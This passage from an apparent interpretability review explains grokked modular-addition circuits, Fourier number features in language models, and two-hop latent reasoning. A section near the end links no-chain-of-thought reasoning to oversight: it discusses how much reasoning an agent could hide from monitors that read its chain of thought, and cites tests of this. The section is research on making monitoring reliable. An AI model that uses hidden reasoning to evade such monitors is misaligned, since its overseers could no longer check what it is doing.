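Only the correct answer, 17, scores 1 on every circle. The five waves peak together there (constructive interference) and partly cancel elsewhere. The table weights the circles equally, whereas the real network gives each its own weight.

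A formula of this kind, with five fitted weights, explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Interventions also support the formula. Nanda and colleagues found that the loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits. Keeping only those five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the network's output was slightly harmful.

### The circuit formed before accuracy rose

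Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could use two measures to track how much of the circuit was present at each point in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its logits, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit for answers it had memorized.

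For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary loss on new pairs stayed flat. Performance on new pairs improved suddenly only after that, while weight decay was removing the rest of the memorized solution. The general circuit had therefore been forming for thousands of epochs before test accuracy improved.

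This result is attractive to anyone hoping to detect a new ability in a model before it appears in the model's behaviour. But both measures depend on knowing which frequencies the fully trained network uses, and Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the transition would happen.

### Disputes over the toy circuit

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* and described a similar network that seemed not to use it. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which lets a network adjust how much it takes from each input position, and the other had constant attention, which always combines the positions in the same proportions. Both networks placed the numbers on circles.

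The Clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Ordinary attention can do this, but constant attention can only add the coordinates. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the second network takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and works out the answer from its direction. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies towards 3, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9. Both sums come to 6 o'clock, and both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the region around the line looks like a pair of pizza slices, so they called this the Pizza algorithm.

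The Pizza algorithm fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have different sums, but both have their midpoint at the centre of the clock. The closer a pair is to being opposite, the weaker the network's answer should be. The constant-attention network showed this weakening. When Zhong and colleagues reduced its number representations to a single circle, a formula that includes the weakening explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

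Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues consider the Clock and Pizza circuits a single algorithm. They examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency formed the flat disc that results from adding two positions on a circle. The supposed Clock network also responded most strongly when its two inputs were close together, which was supposed to identify a Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

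That seems too strong as a verdict on the whole computation. The shared disc appears at the inputs to the neurons, but Zhong and colleagues also found a difference in the networks' outputs. They scored each network from 0 to 1 on how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the distance between the two inputs. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. Two networks could form the same disc and process it differently afterwards. None of these accounts contradicts the claim that the networks place numbers on circles of several periods, but they differ on how the networks combine the positions.

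The architecture also affects the representation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained a network that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, and its neurons' inputs formed a doughnut shape in four dimensions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that in earlier work, one-layer networks without attention used every available frequency, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

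The choice of analysis can matter just as much. Networks that had grokked modular multiplication appeared to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this was an artefact of using a mathematical tool designed for addition. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of a single base number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the paper's analysis arranges the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to add the exponents on circles. In the dispute over the reordering networks of Chughtai and colleagues, a different analysis of the same kind of network also led to a different algorithm.

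### Periodic features in pretrained models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that a language model represents numbers on circles when it adds, even though ordinary addition does not wrap around and so gives the model no obvious use for them. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.74% of held-out questions correctly.

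When the model had to add 15 and 93, some of its components raised the logits of all numbers near 108. Others raised the logits of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 2, 5 or 10. Together these identify the answer, since 108 is the only number close to 108 that ends in 8. The model's attention layers mostly handled the remainders, which use waves with short periods. Its MLP layers, which contain the neurons and process each position in the text separately, mostly handled the estimate of size, which uses waves with long periods. Removing long-period waves from the attention layers, or short-period waves from the MLP layers, did not reduce performance.

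Zhou and colleagues also trained the same architecture on the same sums from random starting weights. This model used only the long-period features and was less accurate. When they gave an untrained model the number embeddings of a pretrained one (the lists of numbers with which a model first represents tokens), it reached perfect test accuracy. The short-period features therefore came from training on text, not from training on addition. In the small transformer, by contrast, the task produced the circles, with periods such as 8.07 that have no meaning outside that network. The language model's periods of 2, 5 and 10 match the decimal system.

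In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three language models without fine-tuning them. On sums of numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B scored 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark described each model's representation of a number as a helix, which combines a straight line that tracks the number's size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

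To test this description, they ran GPT-J on one sum but replaced its activations for the first number with the helix for a different number. They then measured how far this raised the logit of the answer to the sum with the substituted number. The helix raised it by 7.21 at the most effective layer, compared with 8.34 for the model's real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses to add. It did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

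Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the order of steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last position in the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as evidence that the models use the Clock algorithm.

There is good evidence that the models represent the sum as a helix, but weaker evidence that they use the Clock algorithm to compute it. The Pizza algorithm also ends with the sum's position on a circle, so finding that position does not show which method produced it. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They also found that the sum's helix had less causal effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and say the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods the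 models use together.

Nikankin and colleagues studied the same three models but, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark's summary, claim that the models rely on heuristics in specific neurons instead of a definite algorithm. Anthropic's circuit tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 also found something like a lookup table. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the sum, while another found its last digit using features that respond to particular pairs of final digits. GPT-2-XL splits the task in a similar way, although Anthropic described Haiku's method in terms of digits, not waves.

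The heuristic and Fourier accounts overlap. A neuron that responds whenever the sum is even looks like a heuristic when studied alone, but it can also be part of a Fourier feature with period 2. Measuring how much of the neurons' behaviour the waves predict is a better way to compare the accounts. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves and kept roughly 75% of the performance they got with the real inputs. Heuristics that no simple wave describes could contribute to the remaining quarter.

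### How Llama-3.1-8B adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The toy circuit seems especially well suited to such questions, because months repeat every 12 and earlier research found that language models represent them on a circle. A model with that circuit could start at August and rotate halfway around the circle to February. Llama-3.1-8B has the circle but doesn't use it this way.

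The model's mistakes suggest this. For a model that adds months by rotating around a circle, going from December to January is no harder than any other step. Llama-3.1-8B answered every question correctly when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55% when it fell in a later year. Its accuracy also fell from 100% to 61% when hours passed midnight, and from 95% to 65% when days passed the end of the week.

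Feucht and colleagues next looked for where the model combines the month with the number of months to add. They searched for small parts of the activations that each carry one piece of information, so that they could change the month without changing the number, or the reverse. At the last position in the prompt, this worked until the MLP in layer 18. After that layer, they could change the answer but not the month and number separately, so this MLP does most of the combining. But they could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25. The model's circle for the starting month was on the month's own token, earlier in the prompt.

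If the model really computes 6 + 8, its activations at this point should be interchangeable with those from an ordinary sum. Feucht and colleagues tested this in both directions:

- **From sums to months.** They patched activations from "6+8=" into questions about other months, expecting the model to answer "February". Such patches gave the predicted month about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. For hours and weekdays, they worked at least 40% of the time.
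- **From months to sums.** They patched activations from "six months after August" into unrelated sums, expecting the model to answer 14. Across month questions, the model gave the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, if answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, also count. It never answered with a month.

The second test also showed that the model had not yet reduced totals to a position in the year. The totals 3 and 15 both mean March, but patching them led to different numbers. When the model got a month question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching still revealed the correct total, here 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

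Most of the addition in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Feucht and colleagues selected these neurons using the addition task. They then measured the model's accuracy on all four tasks, both with these neurons switched off and with all the other neurons in the layer switched off instead.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons left on in layer 18 | The 28 neurons switched off | Chance |
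|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 days later | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months, 1 to 12 months later | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours, 1 to 24 hours later | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons form groups, each responding to the total with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For "four hours after 18:00", the groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 should produce remainders of 0, 2, 2 and 2. Those remainders fit 2, 22, 42 and so on, and the longer periods help to pick out 22. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons with period 2, the model became more likely to give a neighbouring answer, such as an odd number where the answer was even.

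This is closer to the toy circuit than the phrase "base-10 addition" suggests. Within each group, the neurons combine two numbers into a position on a circle, and the groups together identify the total. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one set of weights mainly reads the starting hour, another mainly reads the number of hours to add, and the neuron multiplies the results. The Clock algorithm needs this kind of multiplication, although Feucht and colleagues only suggest that it helps the model combine the two numbers. Parts of both the toy representation and the toy algorithm therefore recur in Llama-3.1-8B, but the model uses them for ordinary numbers. The circle of months looks most like the toy network's circles, yet it seems to play no part in the addition. A researcher who had found only that circle and assumed the rest of the toy circuit was there too would have got the mechanism wrong and looked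 for the model's errors in the wrong place.

Some of the evidence is weaker. Feucht and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple predictors that read a property from activations, to find the waves in ordinary sums. They could use the directions the probes found to steer the model towards chosen months, but they had to make the waves ten times their normal strength, and steering failed on some questions. They also had no good explanation for why the weekday patching results made sense only if Monday counted as 5, or why steering on weekdays worked best with Saturday as 0. They studied one model, asked only about later times, and did not work out how the model converts 14 to February.

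### Why a Fourier spike is not enough

Many studies look for periodic features by applying a Fourier transform to a model's number embeddings. The transform measures the strength, or power, of the pattern at each period. A spike is a period whose power stands out from its neighbours. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system it examined, from older word embeddings to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. It found the same spikes in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers such as 50 more often than numbers such as 53.

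A list of frequencies can't be used to add, so a spike is poor evidence that a model has learned anything useful about numbers. Fu and colleagues therefore tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its embedding. For a period of 10, the remainder is the last digit. They trained several kinds of network with around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens, and scored the probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The transformer's probe scored 85 for the last digit. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, had even more power at period 10, but its probe scored no better than chance.

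They also proved why this can happen. Sort N numbers into T groups by their remainder when divided by T, and take the average embedding of each group. Then

Φ = N × S

where Φ is the total power at period T and at the shorter periods that divide it evenly, and S measures how far the group averages are from one another. If Φ is zero, all the averages coincide and a linear probe has nothing to separate, so some power at period T is necessary. It is not sufficient, because a probe has to classify individual numbers, and these may be scattered widely around their group's average.

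A version of the construction in their proof makes this concrete. Give each number n an embedding that is a single value:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (number of complete tens in n)

Let A be 1 and let n run from 0 to 999. If B is 0.001, then 23 becomes 3.002, and every number that ends in 3 lies between 3 and 3.1. The last digits form ten clusters that a linear probe can easily tell apart. If B is 10, then 23 stays 23, and the embedding is the ordinary number line, where the last digits repeat from 0 to 9. A linear probe can only divide this line into ten intervals and assign one digit to each, so its accuracy can't exceed 10.9%. Yet Φ is the same in both cases, because B shifts all ten averages by the same amount.

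In this example, the larger B also raises the power at neighbouring periods, so period 10 no longer stands out as a spike. Even a clear spike can be uninformative, as in the LSTM, where the groups differed on average but the numbers within each group varied so much that the groups overlapped.

Fu and colleagues then altered the transformer's training to find out where the usable information comes from. When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the spikes remained but the probe's score fell to chance. When they swapped sequences of numbers between documents, so that the numbers no longer matched the surrounding text, the score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29. When they kept the text but prevented the model from relating one number to another, the score was 45. Number frequencies alone are therefore enough to produce the spikes, but the usable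 structure depends on the context in which numbers appear. The architecture also matters. Adding residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, raised the LSTM's score from chance to 39.

They criticize earlier work, including papers by Nanda and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, for inferring from spikes that a model has learned modular structure. This criticism seems to me only partly fair, because both teams also removed particular frequencies and measured how much performance fell. A successful probe is weaker evidence than such an intervention, because it shows that information is available but not that the model uses it.

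During pretraining on text, the spikes and the probe scores rose smoothly, without the sudden transition of grokking. Language models can therefore develop periodic number features without first memorizing a small dataset, although the networks in the best-known toy examples did memorize one first.

Training on addition alone can also produce these features, but only under some conditions. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, which the models read in blocks of three digits. Each block of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from any carried 1, so the task contains modular addition. All of these models developed spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 and near-perfect probe scores. In another experiment, every number fitted in a single token, so the task didn't contain modular addition. The results then varied with the training method and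 the random starting point, and the probes stayed near chance. With one of the training methods, one run grokked and the other never generalized. The model that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch also used single-token numbers, which may explain why it lacked short-period features.

The periods come from the number system. When Fu and colleagues wrote the sums in base 15, the models learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15. Most pretrained models likewise have little usable information about remainders that don't fit the decimal system. In Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the model that adds months, the probe was perfect for 2, 5 and 10 but no better than chance for 7. A model like this has no ready-made way to count in sevens, which fits the finding that its successor works out weekdays with ordinary addition. DeepSeek-V3 scored 84 for 7, so a larger model may have another method. Researchers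 would need to repeat the patching tests on weekday questions to find out whether it uses one.

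## Combining two stored facts

To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a language model needs two facts: John Lennon performed *Imagine*, and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Lennon is the bridge, because he links the two facts without appearing in the question or the answer. A model can write out the steps before it answers, using chain of thought. If it answers immediately, it has to find and use the bridge inside its activations.

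Questions that require a model to combine two stored facts without writing out intermediate steps are a useful test of transfer. Researchers have found a two-hop circuit in a small grokked transformer, and they can use it to predict which questions other models should get wrong if they work the same way.

### A circuit that needs two copies of a fact

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on an invented world of 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 random facts linking it to other entities, for a total of 40,000 facts. For 95% of the facts, the practised facts, the training data also contained two-hop questions that combined them. The other 5%, the unpractised facts, appeared only on their own.

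The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but until then it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about practised facts. After around 50 times as many steps, it answered almost all of them correctly. However, it still scored zero on questions that combined two unpractised facts after 2 million steps, although it could recall each fact separately.

Wang and colleagues examined the model with activation patching and with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier activation to see which token results. In the grokked model, the layers up to 5 look up the first fact, and the activations then contain the bridge. The layers above combine the bridge with the second relation (such as "spouse") and look up the second fact. The bridge was already present at layer 5 before the model generalized, but its effect on the answer grew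 during grokking, so the model was probably building the second lookup during that time.

A transformer runs through its layers once, in order, so the second lookup can only use facts stored in the upper layers. Training puts a copy of a fact there only if some training question uses it as the second hop. The model failed on unpractised facts because it stored them in the lower layers, where the second lookup could not reach them.

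Even with two copies of each fact, the general circuit needs less storage than memorization. The main run had 7.2 two-hop training questions for every practised fact. Memorizing their answers would add about 274,000 entries to the 40,000 facts, while two copies of every fact take only 80,000 entries in total. The ratio of questions to facts also determined how long generalization took. With 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio did not change the delay, so Wang and colleagues argue that the mix of training data matters more than its size.

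They also trained a model to compare two entities, for example by age. This time the grokked model also succeeded with unpractised facts. It looked up both ages in parallel in the lower layers and compared them in the upper layers, so one copy of each fact was enough. Transformers of this kind can therefore combine unpractised facts, as long as one lookup does not depend on the result of the other.

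### Why the second fact is the obstacle

If this account is right, an unpractised fact should cause trouble only as the second hop. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, using a similar model and invented world. They also tried a looped version of the model, in which the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four. Activations then pass through the same layers twice, so the second lookup can use the same stored facts as the first.

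| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Generalizes after long training | Generalizes |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improves later still | Generalizes |
| Practised | Unpractised | Stays near chance | Generalizes |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Stays near chance | Generalizes |

Zhang and colleagues also explain why training on single facts does not prepare the upper layers to look up facts. When the ordinary model answered a one-hop question, a linear formula predicted its final activations almost perfectly from those at layer 5. The lower layers had already found the answer, and the upper layers only converted it into output. The formula fitted much less well on two-hop questions because the upper layers still had to look up a fact.

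A good linear fit is only indirect evidence, but an intervention supports the same explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on the unpractised facts, feeding in each fact as internal activations instead of tokens. Performance on the two failing types of question improved substantially, even though they added no two-hop questions.

### Late generalization without the circuit

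*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* separates grokking from the circuit in experiments on looped transformers. One model grokked in the usual way and took about a million steps to answer questions about unpractised facts reliably. A second model was also trained on extra two-hop questions that used each of those facts as both the first and the second hop. It needed less than a third as many steps, and whenever it answered correctly, the logit lens showed the bridge entity in its middle layers, as in the first model.

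The researchers conclude that the two models follow the same path and that grokking mostly connects more facts to a path that training has already established. The comparison favours the second model, because the extra questions turned the unpractised facts into practised ones. The logit lens shows only that the bridge is present, so the models could still use it differently. But the result does show that the bridge can appear without a long delay.

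A third model received extra questions that used the unpractised facts only as the second hop. Its accuracy rose long after it had fitted the training data, as in grokking, but it did not reach its answers through the bridge. A late rise in accuracy is therefore poor evidence for any particular circuit. This also applies to reports of delayed generalization in language models, where researchers know even less about what changed inside the model.

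The researchers then taught the models 2,000 new facts. The models with the circuit could immediately use a new fact as the first hop. When the new fact was the second hop, they found the right bridge but not the answer, unless they went through another long period of training or received many more two-hop examples. The third model could not combine new facts with old ones at all. Looping fixed the second hop for facts that Zhang and colleagues had included from the start of training, but it evidently does not guarantee that a model can use facts it learns later.

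### Teaching new facts to pretrained models

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) looked for the same failure in language models that were already trained. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on facts about invented characters, such as whom Russ married and where his spouse was born. For 450 sets of characters, the training data included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without written reasoning steps. For another 243 sets, it included only the separate facts.

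On this second group, the models recalled the separate facts and did well on two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but they scored no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The toy result predicts this failure, since none of these facts had been used as a second hop in training.

The models often succeeded when one of the facts came from pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often answer immediately when asked who created Kevin's favourite programming language. This also fits the toy result, because the new fact comes first and the model has probably used the second fact in many contexts.

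An experiment by Balesni and colleagues fits less well. They trained Llama 3 to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, but accuracy stayed close to chance with or without this intervention. Additional training to make the bridge appear in a middle layer did not help either. If a fact's location were the only problem, storing the facts in this order should have solved it. Accuracy should also have been around 50% without any intervention, because about half the pairs would be in the right order even with facts in random layers.

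One possible reason is that the upper layers stored the second fact in a form that the first lookup could not activate. When Llama 3 learned where Hay was born, the question contained the name "Hay". The two-hop question doesn't contain the name, so the model has to look it up first, and the activations for a name the model has read may differ from those for a name it is about to produce.

Lin, Chen and Xu found such a mismatch in small transformers (*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, 2025). They tried to fix it by adding training examples in which the model receives the name of a bridge and repeats it. With one type of first-hop relation, this brought accuracy on two-hop questions close to 100%, although the models had not trained on any such questions. Accuracy fell steadily as they increased the number of relation types to nine. They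 suggest that pretrained models already have something like these examples, because they learn to copy and restate text.

The remedy may not create a two-step circuit. Lin and colleagues explain the remedy with a one-layer model that adds up a list of scores for each token in the question, so the model cannot look up one fact after another. The following invented scores show how it can still give the right answer.

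| Token in the question | Lennon | Cash | Ono | Carter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Imagine* | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| performer | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| spouse | −5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total for "*Imagine*, performer" | **5** | 3 | −2 | −3 |
| Total for "*Imagine*, performer, spouse" | 0 | −2 | **3** | 2 |

The relation tokens only select the kind of answer, a performer or a spouse. Ono scores highest because *Imagine* gives her one extra point. That point comes from the examples in which the model repeats a name. These examples train the token "Lennon" to raise Lennon's score, while the spouse facts train it to raise Ono's. Gradient descent favours solutions in which tokens share structure, so *Imagine*, which also has to raise Lennon's score, raises Ono's too. Without the repetition examples, Ono and Carter would tie at 2.

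Small GPT-2 models had similar score patterns, and their accuracy fell similarly as the questions became more complex. In fine-tuned language models, correct two-hop answers also coincided with a direct link from subject to answer. This is only a correlation in the large models, but it shows that a correct answer is weak evidence for the grokked circuit.

### The order of the steps in GPT-J and Llama 3

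In the grokked circuit, the bridge has to appear in an earlier layer than the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this order holds in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on real-world questions with two to four hops. They used only questions that a model answered correctly and whose separate facts it also recalled. They copied activations into a new prompt that leads the model to describe them in words, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared in these descriptions.

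On two-hop questions, the first bridge appeared before the answer on average, as the toy circuit predicts. In Llama 3, the first bridge appeared at an average of layer 4.6, at the end of the subject's name, and the answer at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. But on four-hop questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge at layer 5.6. The order also varied between individual questions. Among questions where both could be read, the answer came before the first bridge in 37% of two-hop cases, 46% of three-hop cases and 70% of four-hop cases.

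Liu and colleagues propose that early layers retrieve many entities related to the question, and later attention layers select the answer from them. On this view, going from the bridge to the answer is only the most likely of several routes.

The evidence for the other routes is mixed. On four-hop questions, GPT-J did not show this reversal on average. The first bridge appeared at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5, although only 42 questions qualified. To test whether the early answer affects the output, Liu and colleagues corrupted early activations at the end of the question, where that answer appears. In GPT-J, this did more damage than corrupting activations at the subject. In Llama 3, which shows the reversal most clearly, it did much less, so the early answer seems to matter least there.

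Real facts also allow a shortcut that random facts do not. Many texts mention both *Imagine* and Yoko Ono, so a model can associate the two directly. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. In the invented world of Wang and colleagues, no text pairs the subject of a held-out question with its answer. This makes the circuit easier to study, but it also removes a shortcut that language models can use. The findings of Liu and colleagues show that a strict sequence of lookups does not fully describe these two models, though the models may still use such a sequence for some questions, especially those with two hops.

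### How well larger models combine facts without writing

The toy result also led researchers to expect that language models would be bad at combining facts unless they wrote out the steps. This was largely true of earlier models. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) found that the weakness extends to facts in the prompt. In the test, the prompt gives the birth years of three people, links three more people to them by shared birth years, and asks for the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%.

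Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens of text. With nothing else in the prompt, all of them scored within five points of guessing except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The same models scored at least 99% when the prompt stated the birth year directly, so they could find the year but had trouble following the link.

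This test does not require stored facts, so it provides little evidence about the two copies in the grokked circuit. It also does not establish a limit on transformers. Allen-Zhu tested the models right after pretraining, before any training on reasoning. In earlier experiments with networks of under 100 million parameters, a transformer trained on multi-step examples quickly became almost perfect at a similar task. Balesni and colleagues' models could also combine two invented facts at once when both were in the prompt.

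Newer models are also much better at combining stored facts. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions that make shortcuts unlikely, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Their scores on three-hop questions were 3.9%, 7%, and 34%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

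Gemini 3 Pro scored only 46% on two-hop questions without filler. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler improved its score, even though they contain no information about the answer. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute but no more layers, so a circuit whose only limit is that the second lookup must come in a later layer does not explain the improvement.

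In September 2026, Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, reported a further jump. One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one after whom Belgrade's airport is named. GPT-6 Astra answered it correctly every time without written steps, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 30% of the time. Subramani then made the question longer by describing Belgrade instead of naming it:

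| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

This was an informal test with 24 prompts, but Astra did no worse than Sol on any of them. Its architecture may be part of the reason. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses recurrent depth, passing activations through some of its layers more than once. Wang and colleagues suggested this kind of sharing between layers in 2024 to fix the second hop, and looping fixed it in Zhang and colleagues' small models.

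That would be an impressive prediction from a toy model, but the evidence does not yet establish it, because Astra and Sol may differ in many ways besides looping. Raschka points out in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that a larger model also does more hidden computation before each token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the hidden depth of Astra's computation is not much greater than GPT-4's. Subramani still favours looping as an explanation, because it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. Comparing two models that differ only in looping would test this directly.

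### What changes when a model writes out its steps

Writing out the steps avoids the problem in the grokked circuit. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of its input. The second lookup then starts again at the first layer, so the model needs only one copy of each fact. The name is also in the same form as in any other text. This is why the models of Balesni and colleagues could combine new facts in writing but not silently. The two-hop failure therefore has little effect on the accuracy of models that reason in writing, unless a model skips a step it cannot do silently.

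Whether models can combine stored facts without writing out the steps matters for oversight, because developers monitor AI agents partly by reading their chain of thought. This monitoring works best if an agent cannot do complicated reasoning without writing it down. Models' failures to combine invented facts seem to suggest that they cannot, but Balesni and colleagues warn against relying on these failures, since the same models succeed in other conditions.

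Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a broader range of tasks. It reports results for 14 models on 43 benchmarks, with prompts and output limits that prevent the models from writing any reasoning before they answer. GPT-5.5 could solve about half of the problems that take a person three minutes. Subramani cites early indications that Astra can solve about half of the problems that take a person about 30 minutes, although it still fails some multi-hop questions that a person who has the facts could answer in under two minutes.

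A developer therefore cannot determine from the grokked circuit or two-hop accuracy how much reasoning an agent could hide. Balesni and colleagues recommend a more direct test, in which agents attempt realistic harmful tasks while another model reads their chain of thought and tries to catch them.

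## Features that share dimensions

The circuits for adding numbers and combining facts use features that a network stores as directions in its activations. Activations with n dimensions have room for at most n directions at right angles to one another, and a language model needs far more features than that. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that a model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in a few thousand dimensions at most. The leading explanation for how models do this is superposition, in which the directions overlap. This explanation comes from a toy model, and many of the tools now used on large language models assume that it applies there too.

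### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of numbers and then rebuild it. Each number in the list x stands for one feature. It is zero when the feature is absent, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get a shorter list, and rebuilds the original with the same matrix:

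x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU turns negative values into zero, and b contains a bias for each feature, which training adjusts. Each feature's column in W is its direction in the compressed space. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on more important features.

Without the ReLU, the network does best if it represents as many features as it has dimensions and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the number it represents depends on how often the features are active. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions for five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the directions representing the five features formed a regular pentagon.

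Features A to E sit in order around the pentagon. Neighbours are 72° apart, and the other pairs are 144° apart. An active feature adds to another feature's output in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the other pairs. The table shows the outputs in a simplified case where every direction has length 1, every bias is zero and every active feature has the value 1.

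| Active features | Output for A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A is active alone, the ReLU removes the negative interference and leaves only small false outputs for B and E. Trained networks reduce these with a slightly negative bias and slightly longer directions. When A and C are active together, the output is badly wrong because it is highest for B, which is absent.

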